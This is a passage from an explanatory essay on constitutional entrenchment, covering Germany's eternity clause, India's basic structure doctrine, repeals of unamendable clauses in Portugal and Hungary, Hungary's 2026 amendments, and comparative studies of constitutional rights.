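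The main criticism is that Parliament could default just as a king could. Levinson finds it far from obvious why its members would protect the government's lenders. A majority that included many lenders would want the state to repay its debts, but a majority of landowners whose taxes paid the interest might not. The political scientist David Stasavage argued in a 2003 book that the government's credibility depended on what members of Parliament wanted and which coalitions they formed. On that view, the new institutions made the promise to repay believable only while people who favored repayment controlled them.

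North and Weingast's argument also leaves open why a later king did not take the old powers back. Part of the reason is that James II had lost his throne in the revolution, and his successors knew it. The growth of trade may be another part. Levinson cites research by Acemoglu and colleagues arguing that limits on European monarchs protected merchants' property, that Atlantic trade then made those merchants rich, and that they used their new influence to defend and extend the limits. On this account, property owners gained the power to defend their own guarantee, whereas people whose guarantee keeps them alive but leaves them without influence would not.

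### Whether interest is enough

Each of these accounts explains obedience by what people stand to gain or lose. In *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, a reply to Levinson's 2011 article, Chafetz accepts these mechanisms but argues that some people also obey constitutional limits because they feel a moral obligation to accept the community's judgement about the public good, even when they would have judged differently. The argument draws on an Aristotelian view of politics that influenced the framers of the US Constitution.

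Levinson's later book, *Law for Leviathan* (2024), still emphasises behaviour but extends the puzzle to international law. It treats constitutional law and international law as two versions of one project, which is to make the state obey law instead of only issuing it. Both face two difficulties. No single authority can finally decide what the law requires ("law without settlement"), and no higher power can punish the state for breaking it ("law without the sword"). Scholars of international law have long admitted the second difficulty, but constitutional lawyers seldom have. Levinson concludes that Hobbes was wrong to think that law could not bind a sovereign, but right that such law cannot work in the way that a state's law works on ordinary people.

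*Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost*, a review of the book in the *Michigan Law Review*, welcomes the project but objects that Levinson still partly follows Hobbes, because he counts law as effective only when it makes people do what they would not otherwise want to do. The reviewer thinks this confuses authority with coercion. A general who accepts a court's right to decide may obey without calculating the chance of punishment, and an account based on control explains little of what the court's authority contributed.

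The first American constitution was something like a test of whether a sense of duty would work without enforcement. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress asked the states for money and soldiers but could not compel them to provide either. Madison later wrote that the system had rested on mistaken confidence in "the justice, the good faith, the honor" of the state legislatures. *The Constitutional Choices of 1787 and Their Consequences* (Mittal, Rakove and Weingast, 2010) explains that each state had an incentive to let the others pay, and that by 1780 the taxes they raised were clearly inadequate for the war. The test was severe because the war was long and the states had limited capacity to tax. They did contribute something, but a shared cause and a sense of honour did not produce enough money even when independence was at stake.

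The interest-based accounts face a similar difficulty. In Weingast's game each group acts as one player, but a real group may have a million members. Each member who joins a rising against the ruler takes a personal risk but hardly changes the outcome. A selfish member would stay at home and hope that the others go, just as the states hoped that others would pay. Standing organisations such as unions and churches can reduce this problem by rewarding those who turn out, and comparisons between countries suggest that rights exercised through such bodies fare better than others. But somebody still has to take the first risks, often before any reward is likely, and a sense of duty is one of the few motives that would lead a person to do so. The Federalist voters of 1800 may have acted from duty, or they may have feared that the next government would use the same powers against them. We cannot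 tell which from their votes alone.

We can add duty to the compliance condition. Suppose a ruler who breaks the rule feels guilt equal to a loss of M, whether or not anybody punishes the breach. The ruler then complies when p is greater than (G − M)/(G + L). With G = 3, L = 6 and M = 1, the threshold drops from one third to two ninths, so a weaker threat is enough. If M is greater than 3, the ruler complies even when p is zero.

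A constitution cannot depend on an M of that size, because the rulers who most need restraining are likely to have the smallest M. Duty is more dependable among the many people who could resist a breach. A judge who rules against the government at some risk to their career, or an officer who refuses an unlawful order, raises p even when the ruler has no conscience.

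## How do eternity clauses work, and who enforces them?

An eternity clause can put judges in the awkward position of having to declare a constitutional amendment void even though the legislature followed every step for passing it, perhaps with two thirds of its members in favour. The best-known eternity clause is Article 79(3) of the German constitution, the Basic Law of 1949. Its drafters wrote it after the Nazis destroyed the Weimar constitution while keeping up an appearance of legality.

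### What Article 79(3) protects

Germany's parliament can amend most of the Basic Law with the support of two thirds of the members of the Bundestag (the elected lower house) and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments). Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in making federal law, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20.

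Article 1 of Germany's Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable and makes the basic rights binding on the legislature, the executive and the courts. Article 20 describes the country as "a democratic and social federal state" (*Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, 1949, official translation available from DREDF). It also derives all state authority from the people and requires every branch to obey the law.

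The clause names Articles 1 and 20 but not the articles between them, so rights such as free speech and property are protected only indirectly. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on a European Union treaty, *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), parliament may not remove the substance of elementary rights that are indispensable to human dignity, but it may change the rest.

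The table gives an example of each kind of limit.

| Protected matter | An amendment could not | An amendment could |
|---|---|---|
| Division into states | replace the states with a single central government | merge two states |
| The states' part in legislation | shut the states out of federal lawmaking | change which laws need the Bundesrat's consent |
| Human dignity | permit torture | narrow the right to asylum |
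| Democracy | abolish elections | lengthen the terms of future parliaments |
| The social state | end all public responsibility for people in need | change the form of a particular benefit |

The last row is the most relevant to a guaranteed income. Amendments cannot remove the principle of a social state, but Article 20 sets no amount, so judges have had to work out what the state owes in rulings on minimum subsistence.

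Article 20 also gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who seeks to abolish the constitutional order, "if no other remedy is available". Parliament added this right in 1968 as the article's fourth paragraph. It lets the public defend the constitution as a last resort. In terms of Weingast's game, the right might help people and officials act together, because they know in advance that resistance is lawful. But people who resist and fail will probably face judges chosen by the usurpers.

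Most German scholars think Article 79(3) does not protect the right of resistance. If it did, any two-thirds majority could make its own preferences eternal by adding them to Article 20. The right also fits oddly with Article 93, which let people complain to the Constitutional Court that the state had violated their right to resist. The right applies only when no other remedy exists, and a court able to hear that complaint would be another remedy.

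Under Article 146, the Basic Law ceases to apply on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers explain this by distinguishing the amending power, which parliament holds under the constitution, from constituent power, the people's authority to make a constitution. Article 79(3) limits the amending power. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the same limits would bind the people if they used Article 146.

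### How the German court has applied the clause

The Constitutional Court cannot open a case on its own initiative. The federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can ask it to review a law, and individuals can complain that the state has violated their rights. Amendments have reached the court by all of these routes.

The first major case concerned wiretapping. In 1968 parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls, to allow the intelligence services to listen in without telling the people concerned. The amendment also let a body appointed by the legislature review the surveillance in place of the courts. The state of Hesse and several individuals argued that this violated human dignity and the rule of law. In December 1970 the Court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority read Article 79(3) narrowly,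 as barring amendments that would abolish the constitutional order and give a dictatorship legal form, but still allowing parliament to modify basic principles for good reasons. It also required the authorities to inform people afterwards, once doing so would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance. The dissenters thought that the clause forbade much more than a return to dictatorship, and that secret surveillance without access to a court treated people as mere objects of the state.

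A 1998 amendment to Article 13 allowed the police to bug the homes of people suspected of especially serious crimes, normally on the order of three judges. In March 2004 the Court upheld this amendment too, but it struck down large parts of the ordinary law that implemented it. The police had to stop listening when a conversation entered the core of private life, such as an intimate talk between husband and wife. This left them with less power than Parliament had intended. Two of the eight judges would have declared the amendment itself void.

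In the 2009 case, the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the Treaty of Lisbon, which expanded the European Union's powers, and a linked amendment to the Basic Law. Opponents argued that the treaty would leave German voters with too little to decide. The Left Party's parliamentary group could not raise this argument because, as the court explained, democracy is not a right that belongs to the Bundestag. Individual citizens could raise it, and so invoke the eternity clause, through their right to vote, since a vote for a parliament without real powers would be worth little.

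The Court upheld both the treaty and the amendment. It objected only to an accompanying law that gave parliament too small a role in later European decisions, and it blocked ratification until parliament corrected the law. But it also held that nobody may balance the principle of democracy against other interests, that no constitutional body has the power to amend the protected principles, and that the Court monitors compliance with this limit. In *Lisbon*, a comment on the judgment, Schonberger (2009) observes that the Court's argument rests essentially on its reading of Article 79(3).

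Germany's Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under the eternity clause. In 1996 it held that parliament could abolish the constitutional right to asylum. The clause may deter parties from proposing amendments that would violate it, or the judges may have read it so narrowly that almost no amendment would. Postwar German majorities have also shown no wish to abolish democracy, so the clause has never faced the attack it was written to prevent. Its visible effects have been smaller: a duty to tell people about past surveillance, a stricter law on bugging homes and a delay to a treaty.

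### How such clauses spread

Unamendable provisions existed before Germany's eternity clause. Article V of the US Constitution still forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. Until 1808 it also barred amendments to the clause protecting the slave trade, an early sign that drafters can use unamendable provisions for any purpose.

For the book *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), Yaniv Roznai surveyed the world's constitutions and found an unamendable provision in 17 percent of those written between 1789 and 1944, 27 percent of those from 1945 to 1988, and more than half of those from 1989 to 2013. These figures include many constitutions that have since lapsed, so they are a better measure of what drafters wanted than of what protects people today. The provisions protect widely different things, from a republic in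 many constitutions to the monarchy and Islam in Morocco's.

An eternity clause is easy to write but hard to enforce against a government that has the votes for an amendment.

### Limits that no text sets

India's constitution has no eternity clause, but its Supreme Court created a similar limit in 1973. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, had sued to stop the state from taking monastery land under its land reforms. While the case was pending, Parliament amended the constitution to confirm that it could change any part, including the fundamental rights, and to shield some redistributive laws from judicial review. The Court therefore also had to decide how far Parliament's power to amend the constitution extended.

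Thirteen judges heard the case and split seven to six. The majority accepted that Parliament could amend any article, but held that it could not alter the constitution's "basic structure". They reasoned that an amended constitution is still the same constitution, so the power to amend it cannot include the power to destroy and replace it. The German lawyer Dietrich Conrad had made a similar argument in a 1965 lecture at an Indian university, asking whether Parliament could use its amending power to restore rule by an emperor. The dissenters answered that the text contained no such limit and that judges had no authority to add one.

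The result, known as the basic structure doctrine, is more flexible but less predictable than a written clause. The judges in the majority gave overlapping lists of essential features, which included democratic government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism, and later judges could add to them. In the case itself, the Court left the land reforms in place and struck down only the part of one amendment that would have stopped judges from checking whether a law really served the redistributive aim Parliament claimed for it.

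The government responded within days by appointing A. N. Ray, who had dissented, as Chief Justice over three more senior judges, all of whom had been in the majority. The doctrine faced a harder test in the Emergency that began in 1975.

Taiwan's constitution has no eternity clause either. In September 1999 its National Assembly, whose main task was to amend the constitution, voted by secret ballot to extend its own members' terms by about two years. It also replaced direct elections for later assemblies with a system that gave parties seats in proportion to their votes in a different election. The Council of Grand Justices, Taiwan's constitutional court, declared the amendments void in Interpretation 499, on 24 March 2000. It objected to the secret ballot because voters could not see how their representatives had voted. It also found that some provisions, including those on the democratic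 republic, popular sovereignty, basic rights, and checks and balances, are so essential that changing them would destroy the constitutional order.

The Assembly gave way. In April 2000 it amended the constitution again, giving up most of its own powers. It also took lifetime judicial benefits away from justices who had not been career judges, which many people in Taiwan saw as revenge.

In a recent case from Seychelles, the National Assembly passed the Tenth Amendment to the constitution on 31 May 2022, allowing the armed forces to enforce domestic law outside emergencies. Members voted along party lines, the Seychelles News Agency reported, and the ruling party held 25 of the 35 seats, enough to reach the required two-thirds majority alone. The national human rights commission, the Ombudsman and the bar association sued that September. They argued that the amendment undermined due process,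 the rule of law and human rights, according to the broadcaster SBC. The Constitutional Court declared the amendment unconstitutional in late July 2026 (Joubert, 2026, *Court invalidates 10th Constitutional Amendment*).

According to the Constitutional Court of Seychelles' *Civil Cases for Hearing* (2026), the petitioners had asked for a declaration that the amendment contravened article 1 of the constitution, whose one short sentence calls the country "a sovereign democratic Republic". The petition could succeed in two ways. Judges might hold that no amendment may damage democracy, which would resemble India's basic structure doctrine. Or they might find that the Assembly had indirectly altered the chapter containing article 1 without holding the referendum required to change it. On the second view, the amendment would be lawful if voters approved it, so the chapter would be hard to change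 but not unamendable. A declaration of unconstitutionality therefore does not by itself show that a country has adopted the basic structure doctrine.

In 2026, Senegal's top court struck down an amendment that would have changed the balance of power in government, ten days after parliament adopted it, according to Reuters' *Senegal's top court calls parliament-backed reform 'unconstitutional'* (2026). The same year, the Supreme Court of the Maldives upheld an amendment that removes members of parliament who leave or are expelled from their party, as MV+'s *Supreme Court Upholds Anti-Defection Constitutional Amendment* (2026) reported. The judges found no conflict with the constitution, even though the amendment gives party leaders a strong hold over their members.

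### Judges as guardians, and Suteu's doubts

The best argument for having courts enforce eternity clauses is that legislators would otherwise judge their own case. Members of Taiwan's Assembly, for example, were voting themselves two more years in office, and judges had less to gain from the outcome. A ruling can also serve as a focal point, because open defiance of a court is easy to recognise.

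Speed also matters, and it varies between courts. The Senegalese judges ruled in days, whereas the Seychelles petition took almost four years, partly because of a dispute over the judges themselves. The petitioners wanted the panel to step aside. The Seychelles News Agency's *Application for recusal of panel of Seychelles Constitutional Court judges* reports that in May 2024 the Court of Appeal sent their request to judges who had played no part in preparing the amendment. Wavel Ramkalawan, the president who had signed the amendment, was out of office by the time of the ruling. He welcomed the decision against it (Esparon, 2026, *Former President Ramkalawan challenges Assomption Inquiry*), perhaps because he valued limits on the army more after losing command of it.

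The constitutional scholar Silvia Suteu doubts that eternity clauses reliably protect democracy. In *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, Suteu (2024) argues that they can entrench a party's hold on power and fix a country's political identity in a way that excludes some of its people. Drafters often use them to protect an official language, a religion, secularism or territorial unity. A party that wants to change any of these peacefully can then look like an enemy of the state, and its rivals gain a legal reason to remove it from elections.

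Turkey is the clearest example. Its constitution makes secularism and territorial integrity unamendable. One study that Suteu cites counts 27 bans there between 1961 and 2019 of parties that the courts considered Kurdish separatist or Islamist. Another finds that Turkey accounted for 16 of the 52 party bans in Europe between 1983 and 2015. Some of the banned parties had many seats in parliament or had been in government.

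Turkey's Constitutional Court has also struck down an amendment on these grounds. In February 2008, 411 of the 550 members of parliament voted for changes meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. The court annulled the changes that June to enforce the eternity clause protecting secularism, although the constitution allowed it to review amendments only for procedural faults. The decision kept some women out of university.

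The European Court of Human Rights accepted Turkey's ban on the Islamist Welfare Party, partly because some of its leaders had left open the use of force, but it condemned several Turkish bans on Kurdish parties. Germany's judges have been more careful than Turkey's. They banned the Communist Party and a successor to the Nazi party in the 1950s, but in 2017 they declined to ban the neo-Nazi NPD because it had no realistic chance of achieving its aims. They also held that a ban must rest on a few principles essential to a free democracy, rather than on everything in Article 79(3). A German party may therefore campaign for a monarchy or a centralised state, even though no amendment could lawfully introduce either.

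This comparison suggests that the content of a clause matters as much as the court's courage. A clause that protects elections, free debate and equal citizenship lets losing parties try again, while one that protects a national identity can place a permanent minority under lasting suspicion. But even a clause about democracy can affect who wins. In 2009, weeks before an early parliamentary election was due, the Czech Constitutional Court annulled the constitutional law that had brought it forward, and the election took place the following May. Suteu counts this among the cases in which a court's defence of democracy may interfere with electoral competition.

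Suteu expects misuse to be most likely in fragile democracies, which are also the countries most likely to adopt eternity clauses. Turkey fits this expectation, but Taiwan was a young democracy in 2000 and its court stopped an obvious abuse. Suteu presents the cases as illustrations, so they show that eternity clauses can backfire but not how often. The cases also pose a problem for the critics, because a country that dropped judicial enforcement would have to trust its legislature to respect the limits, which Taiwan's Assembly had just failed to do.

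### Protecting the German court itself

For 75 years, the court that enforces Germany's eternity clause had little constitutional protection itself. According to the text hosted by DREDF, the Basic Law had the Bundestag and the Bundesrat each elect half the judges, but left the Court's organisation and procedure to an ordinary federal law. A simple majority in the Bundestag could therefore have added a third panel and filled it with loyal judges, or changed the procedure so that cases took years. Poland's government had used ordinary laws in much this way against its constitutional court after 2015, and the rise of the far-right AfD made German politicians worry about their own court.

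In December 2024 the Bundestag voted by 600 to 69 to put the main rules on the Federal Constitutional Court into the Basic Law, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day. The constitution now fixes the number of judges at 16, in two panels of eight, with single terms of 12 years and retirement at 68. It also states that the Court is independent of the other constitutional bodies and that its decisions bind them. Changing any of this requires a two-thirds majority in both houses.

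The timing was fortunate for the amendment's supporters, because in the Bundestag elected in February 2025 the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens together held 413 of the 630 seats, seven short of two thirds.

The amendment left out the important rule that electing a judge requires a two-thirds vote, which makes the parties choose candidates acceptable to their rivals. That rule remains in an ordinary law, which a simple majority can repeal. Writing it into the constitution would have made it safer, but would also have entrenched the power of any party with more than a third of the seats to block appointments. In case of such a blockade, the amendment allows parliament to provide that if one house fails to elect a judge in time, the other may do so.

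## Can an entrenched rule be removed by lawful means?

A legislature can sometimes remove an entrenched rule without breaking any law. Constitutions usually protect a rule through a separate clause that requires a supermajority to amend it or forbids amendment. If nothing protects that clause, legislators can repeal it and then change the rule. Israel's ban on transferring authority over Jerusalem has this gap.

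Removing the protected rule is therefore only as hard as making the easier of the two changes. The table gives the numbers for Israel and for two countries whose parliaments have used this loophole.

| Country | Protected matter | Votes the text demanded | Votes needed to repeal the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, since 2018 | ban on transferring authority over Jerusalem | 80 of 120 | 61 of 120 |
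| Hungary, 1995–2010 | adopting the rules for drafting a new constitution | 309 of 386 | 258 of 386 |
| Portugal, until 1989 | collective ownership of the main means of production | no number was enough | 167 of 250 |

Voters can take the same two steps. Calling a constitutional convention in Michigan once required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so leaving the question blank was in effect a no vote. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* describes how voters relaxed this requirement in 1960 and approved a convention in 1961 by only 23,421 votes, too few under the old rule. Belgium's constitution requires an election between the two votes on an amendment. Its parties changed this rule so that the parliament elected in 2010 could amend a list of provisions without another election.

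Drafters can close the gap by making the protecting clause cover itself. South Africa's three-quarters rule for amending the founding values also applies to amending the rule itself. Germany's Article 79(3) does not mention itself, but most German lawyers read it as if it did.

### Ross's puzzle

The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought it was logically impossible for an amendment rule to authorise its own replacement. In a 1969 article in the philosophy journal *Mind*, Ross considered section 88 of Denmark's constitution. Parliament must pass an amendment both before and after an election, and a majority in a referendum must then approve it, including at least 40 percent of the whole electorate. Suppose Danes use this procedure to adopt an easier one. We might justify the new rule like this:

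1. Danes may amend the constitution only by the procedure in section 88.
2. They used that procedure to adopt a new amendment rule.
3. They may therefore amend the constitution only by the new rule.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which cannot happen in a valid argument whose premises are all true. Ross also held that a sentence that refers to itself has no meaning, and that section 88 therefore could not regulate its own amendment.

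Yet countries do change their amendment rules, and Denmark had done so. Amendments there used to need the support of 45 percent of the electorate, and one failed in 1939 with about 44.5 percent. In 1953 a new constitution passed with just under 46 percent and lowered the requirement to 40 percent.

Ross did not want to call such changes void. He proposed an unwritten higher rule behind section 88. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that section 88 sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. Nobody can amend the higher rule by legal means.

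The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the puzzle in 1964. He argued that the contradiction disappears once we add dates, because the old rule applies until Danes replace it and the new rule applies from then on. Joseph Raz defended a similar view in 1972. Peter Suber, in a 1990 book on self-amendment, took the paradox more seriously but denied that law has to obey formal logic. He argued that a new amendment rule is valid if people and officials accept it.

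Hart's reply seems sufficient. If a lease allows changes only in writing, landlord and tenant can agree in writing to allow changes by email, and nobody finds this puzzling. But the reply does little to help someone who wants a rule to last, because it lets people use the old procedure to create a weaker one. Suber's reply raises Madison's concern again, because a rule that depends on acceptance needs people who would refuse to accept its removal.

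### Portugal drops an unamendable clause

Portugal adopted its constitution in April 1976, two years after army officers overthrew a dictatorship. The revolutionary governments had nationalised the banks, the insurers and much of heavy industry. Article 290 listed principles that every later amendment had to respect, including collective ownership of the main means of production, land and natural resources. Another article described the nationalisations as irreversible. But Article 290 did not list itself among the protected principles, and parliament could amend the constitution by a two-thirds majority.

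The first major revision, in 1982, left the protection of collective ownership in place. In 1987 the Social Democrats, a centre-right party despite their name, won 148 of the 250 seats and wanted to privatise. They could pass ordinary laws alone, and in 1988 they passed one that allowed the state to sell minority stakes in public companies. To go further they needed 167 votes, so they had to negotiate with the Socialists, who had 60 seats.

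The two parties reached an agreement in October 1988 and passed the revision the next year. The revision replaced collective ownership in the list of protected principles with the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership. It also removed the statement that the nationalisations were irreversible and let parliament authorise full privatisation. Jorge Miranda, a leading Portuguese constitutional lawyer, had defended a "double revision", in which one amendment lifts the limit and a later one changes what it protected, but parliament did both in a single law.

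Critics of double revision object that a limit is worthless if the people it binds can delete it. Portugal's clause had some value. It probably delayed full privatisation, and it gave the Socialists a strong bargaining position. But it worked like a two-thirds rule, and an economic guarantee written as permanent lasted only until the two largest parties agreed to end it.

### Hungary's four-fifths rule

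In Hungary a single political alliance could take both steps. The country's constitution formally dated from 1949, though the democratic reforms of 1989 had rewritten most of it, and two thirds of parliament could amend it. In 1995 a coalition with 72 percent of the seats added a requirement that parliament adopt the rules for drafting a new constitution by a four-fifths vote, so that the coalition could not write one alone.

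In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its small ally won 263 of the 386 seats, five more than they needed for a two-thirds majority but 46 short of four fifths. That July they used their two-thirds majority to repeal the four-fifths rule, which was lawful because the rule did not require a four-fifths vote for its own repeal.

They then wrote a new constitution, the Fundamental Law. The bill needed the votes of two thirds of the members, according to an April 2011 committee paper, the Országgyűlés' *kiegészítő ajánlás a Magyarország Alaptörvénye címmel benyújtott T/2627. számú törvényjavaslat vitájához* (2011), and it passed by 262 to 44. The preamble of *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) still declares the communist constitution of 1949 invalid, although parliament adopted the new constitution under the amendment rules of the old one, as revised. Ross could say that the old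 authority had named its successor. It is harder to see how a successor can inherit authority from a text it declares invalid, so Suber's appeal to acceptance fits this case better.

Fidesz then entrenched much more than the constitution. The Fundamental Law reserves about 35 areas for "cardinal laws", which need a two-thirds majority (Gizińska, 2026, *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*). These laws covered matters as ordinary as taxes and family policy. Fidesz also gave long terms to the heads of courts and oversight bodies, so its appointees could stay after it lost power.

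### From 54 percent of the votes to 70 percent of the seats

These defences worked only against a government with less than two thirds of the seats. On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, more than the 133 needed for two thirds. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that Tisza won about 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the votes, while Fidesz won 26 percent of the seats with 38 percent of the votes. In 2022 Fidesz had won 67.8 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the votes.

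Hungary's electoral system produces such majorities in two ways. Voters elect 106 members in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, so a party with a steady lead across the country can take nearly all of these seats. The other 93 seats go to national party lists. Each list's total includes votes cast for the party's losing district candidates, which helps smaller parties, but it also includes votes that the party's winning candidates did not need. If a winner has 30,000 votes and the runner-up 20,000, the winner's party gets another 9,999 votes for its list.

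A purely proportional system would have given Tisza about 107 seats, 26 too few to amend the constitution. A two-thirds rule is meant to make a government seek its opponents' agreement, but an election law can remove that need without changing the rule.

### The amendments of June and July 2026

Parliament passed the Sixteenth Amendment in June by 135 votes to 50, with six abstentions (Telegrafi, *Hungarian president signs law, Orban can never become prime minister again*). The amendment limits prime ministers to eight years in office and counts terms served since 1990. Orbán had already served far longer, so he cannot become prime minister again. In an interview, he called the idea of keeping anyone away from the people "pretty funny" (Telex, *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law*, 2026). Uitz (2026), in *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy*, notes that the limit also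 binds Magyar and may be a gesture of self-restraint.

The Seventeenth Amendment, which parliament adopted on 13 July, ended President Tamás Sulyok's term, which was due to run until March 2029. A Fidesz-dominated parliament had elected him. Magyar could have tried impeachment but said he wanted to preserve the dignity of the office, according to JURIST's *Hungary PM threatens to remove president by amending constitution* (2026). Sulyok signed the amendment himself. In August parliament replaced him with András Baka, whom Orbán had pushed out as head of the Supreme Court in 2011, as DW (2026) reported.

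The July amendment also restored a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the 15, including the court's president. It shortened the list of matters that need cardinal laws and abolished the Budget Council's veto over the budget. Fidesz appointees on the council could have used it to block a budget, and the president could then have dissolved parliament. The amendment also bars anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from standing again.

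### Restoring or repeating?

Magyar's government argues that it cannot restore the rule of law while officials chosen by Fidesz can block its reforms. Poland's recent experience supports this argument. Donald Tusk's government took office in 2023 without the votes to amend the constitution, and presidential vetoes defeated its plan for judicial reform, as Uitz recounts. Supporters also note that parts of the July amendment restrain Tisza. The Constitutional Court can again review tax and budget laws in full and choose its own president, and judges have more say in who runs the courts.

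Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compared the removals to the Fidesz era and objected that they lacked due process. Other critics fear that any future two-thirds majority could now dismiss a prosecutor or an auditor by name. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026) considers the five days given for public comment on the proposal far too short.

These three lawyers, who work for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, accept some removals. They think Sulyok's conduct could justify removing him, but that the government should have explained its reasons in detail. They would have gone further with the Constitutional Court and ended the term of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition involvement. In their view, this objective test would respect the rule of law better than an age limit that happens to apply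 to four judges.

The case for restoration is strongest where the amendment gives power to bodies that Tisza does not control, and weakest for the 12-year limit on members of parliament. By Gizińska's count, the limit will stop 22 of the 52 Fidesz members from standing again. Tisza is a new party, so the limit will have little effect on it at the next election. The government also barely explained why the change was urgent.

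### Plans for a new constitution

Tisza could lawfully adopt a new constitution with its own votes, as Fidesz did in 2011, but it has promised wide consultation and a referendum. On 4 December 2026 the government published a draft law on the process and invited comments until 15 January. Molnár (2026) reports in *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt* that a 40-member body would help prepare the constitution's text. The governing party would nominate ten members, the opposition groups in parliament six, and parties without seats four. Civil society organisations, legal bodies and academic institutions would choose the other 20.

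Magyar expects the work to take about a year. Bódog's *A Miniszterelnökség szerint tudják tartani az ígéretet* (2026) reports that Magyar has also said it could fail, because voters will decide on the final text. *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026), published in Magyar Nemzet, a newspaper close to Fidesz, warns that the referendum could easily be invalid under the present rules. Those rules have required more than half of all eligible voters to cast a valid vote, so opponents might defeat the constitution by staying at home.

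Tisza also wants to make it harder for any party to win a constitutional majority, as Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026) reported in July. Magyar said in December that the election law would have to change and the next election would follow the new rules. A more proportional system would strengthen the two-thirds requirement without altering its wording. It would also reduce Tisza's own chance of keeping a two-thirds majority, so passing it would be better evidence of self-restraint than a promise to consult.

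### Replacing the whole constitution

Hungary's 2011 constitution is also an example of replacement, which can remove even clauses that protect themselves. Mendy (2026), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment and Re-enactment*, argues that entrenchment protects a clause from amendment but not necessarily from the adoption of a new constitution. The Gambia's 2020 draft constitution, for example, dropped the word "secular" from the entrenched description of the country as a "Sovereign Secular Republic".

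The Gambian attempt failed because the constitution's rules for entrenched clauses also covered replacement. The draft needed the votes of three quarters of all members of the National Assembly before it could go to a referendum, but it passed by only 31 votes to 23, short of that threshold. Many supporters of President Adama Barrow opposed it because it would have counted the term he was serving towards a new two-term limit. Drafters can therefore obstruct this route by requiring at least as much support for a new constitution as for changing the best-protected clause in the old one, though they cannot stop people from abandoning the old constitution.

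### Asking a court to reinterpret a clear limit

Honduras's 1982 constitution barred former presidents from holding the office again and made that ban unamendable. It also made the unamendability clause itself unamendable, so nobody could use one amendment to repeal the clause and a second to lift the ban. Officials who proposed changing the ban were to lose their posts immediately and stay out of public office for ten years.

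In April 2015 the constitutional chamber of Honduras's Supreme Court declared the ban on presidential re-election inapplicable. A former president and a group of legislators from the governing National Party had argued that it violated human rights, including free expression and equal participation in politics. The free-speech argument gave the judges some reason to strike down the punishment for proposing reform, but they could have done that and kept the ban. President Juan Orlando Hernández, also of the National Party, ran again in 2017 and won after a disputed count.

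Bolivia's 2009 constitution allowed a president one consecutive re-election. In February 2016, about 51 percent of voters rejected an amendment that would have let Evo Morales run again. His party then challenged the limit before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in November 2017 that it violated the American Convention on Human Rights. The convention lists the grounds on which states may restrict the right to stand for office. The list includes age, nationality and criminal conviction, but not previous service as president.

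The reading was literal but treated an ordinary democratic safeguard as a human rights violation. Morales ran in 2019 and resigned amid protests over the result. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the treaty, advised that nobody has a right to unlimited re-election. Bolivia's tribunal abandoned its 2017 position in December 2023. Opponents in both countries had no amendment to vote down, because the judges had left the constitutional text unchanged.

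### Barring courts from reviewing amendments

Legislators can also take away the courts' power to review constitutional amendments. In September 2024 Mexico's governing coalition amended the constitution to make judges stand for election, and opponents challenged the change in court. On 31 October a second amendment barred all legal challenges to constitutional amendments, including pending cases. Five days later, seven of the Supreme Court's 11 justices supported striking down parts of the judicial reform, but the proposal needed eight votes, so the reform stood.

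Slovakia's Constitutional Court annulled part of a constitutional amendment on judges in January 2019. Parliament responded in December 2020 by removing the court's power to review amendments, in a package that passed with 91 votes when it needed 90.

Fidesz had done much the same in Hungary in March 2013, after the Constitutional Court struck down several provisions that the party had tried to give constitutional rank. The Fourth Amendment put those provisions into the Fundamental Law and limited the court to checking whether parliament had followed the correct procedure. When opponents challenged the Fourth Amendment, the court replied that it could no longer judge the content of amendments, including that one. The same limit applied in July 2026 to President Sulyok, a former head of the court whom Fidesz had chosen as president. He said that he had no constitutional means of challenging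 the amendment that removed him, according to XpatLoop's *Sulyok Signs Amendment that Ends His Mandate as Hungarian President* (2026).

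## What do large comparisons of countries show?

The Honduran and Bolivian cases show that a clear written limit can fail, but not how often limits fail or whether governments behave better with them. To find out, researchers have coded the text of nearly every national constitution since the Second World War and compared it with records of what governments did.

### Rights with an organization behind them

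The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested six political rights in this way. They expected organizational rights, which people exercise through a standing body such as a union or a party, to be more effective than individual rights such as free speech. A union already has members and leaders, and an attack on the right to unionize threatens its existence. It therefore has the means and a motive to resist, which Madison wanted each branch of government to have.

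Countries with and without a constitutional right may differ in many other ways, so comparing them directly could mislead. Chilton and Versteeg therefore placed each country on a scale, year by year, according to all the rights in its constitution. They used that position to calculate how likely the constitution was to include a given right, such as the right to unionize. They then matched countries that had the right with countries that lacked it but were similarly likely to have it. Among the matched countries, only organizational rights were associated with better practice.

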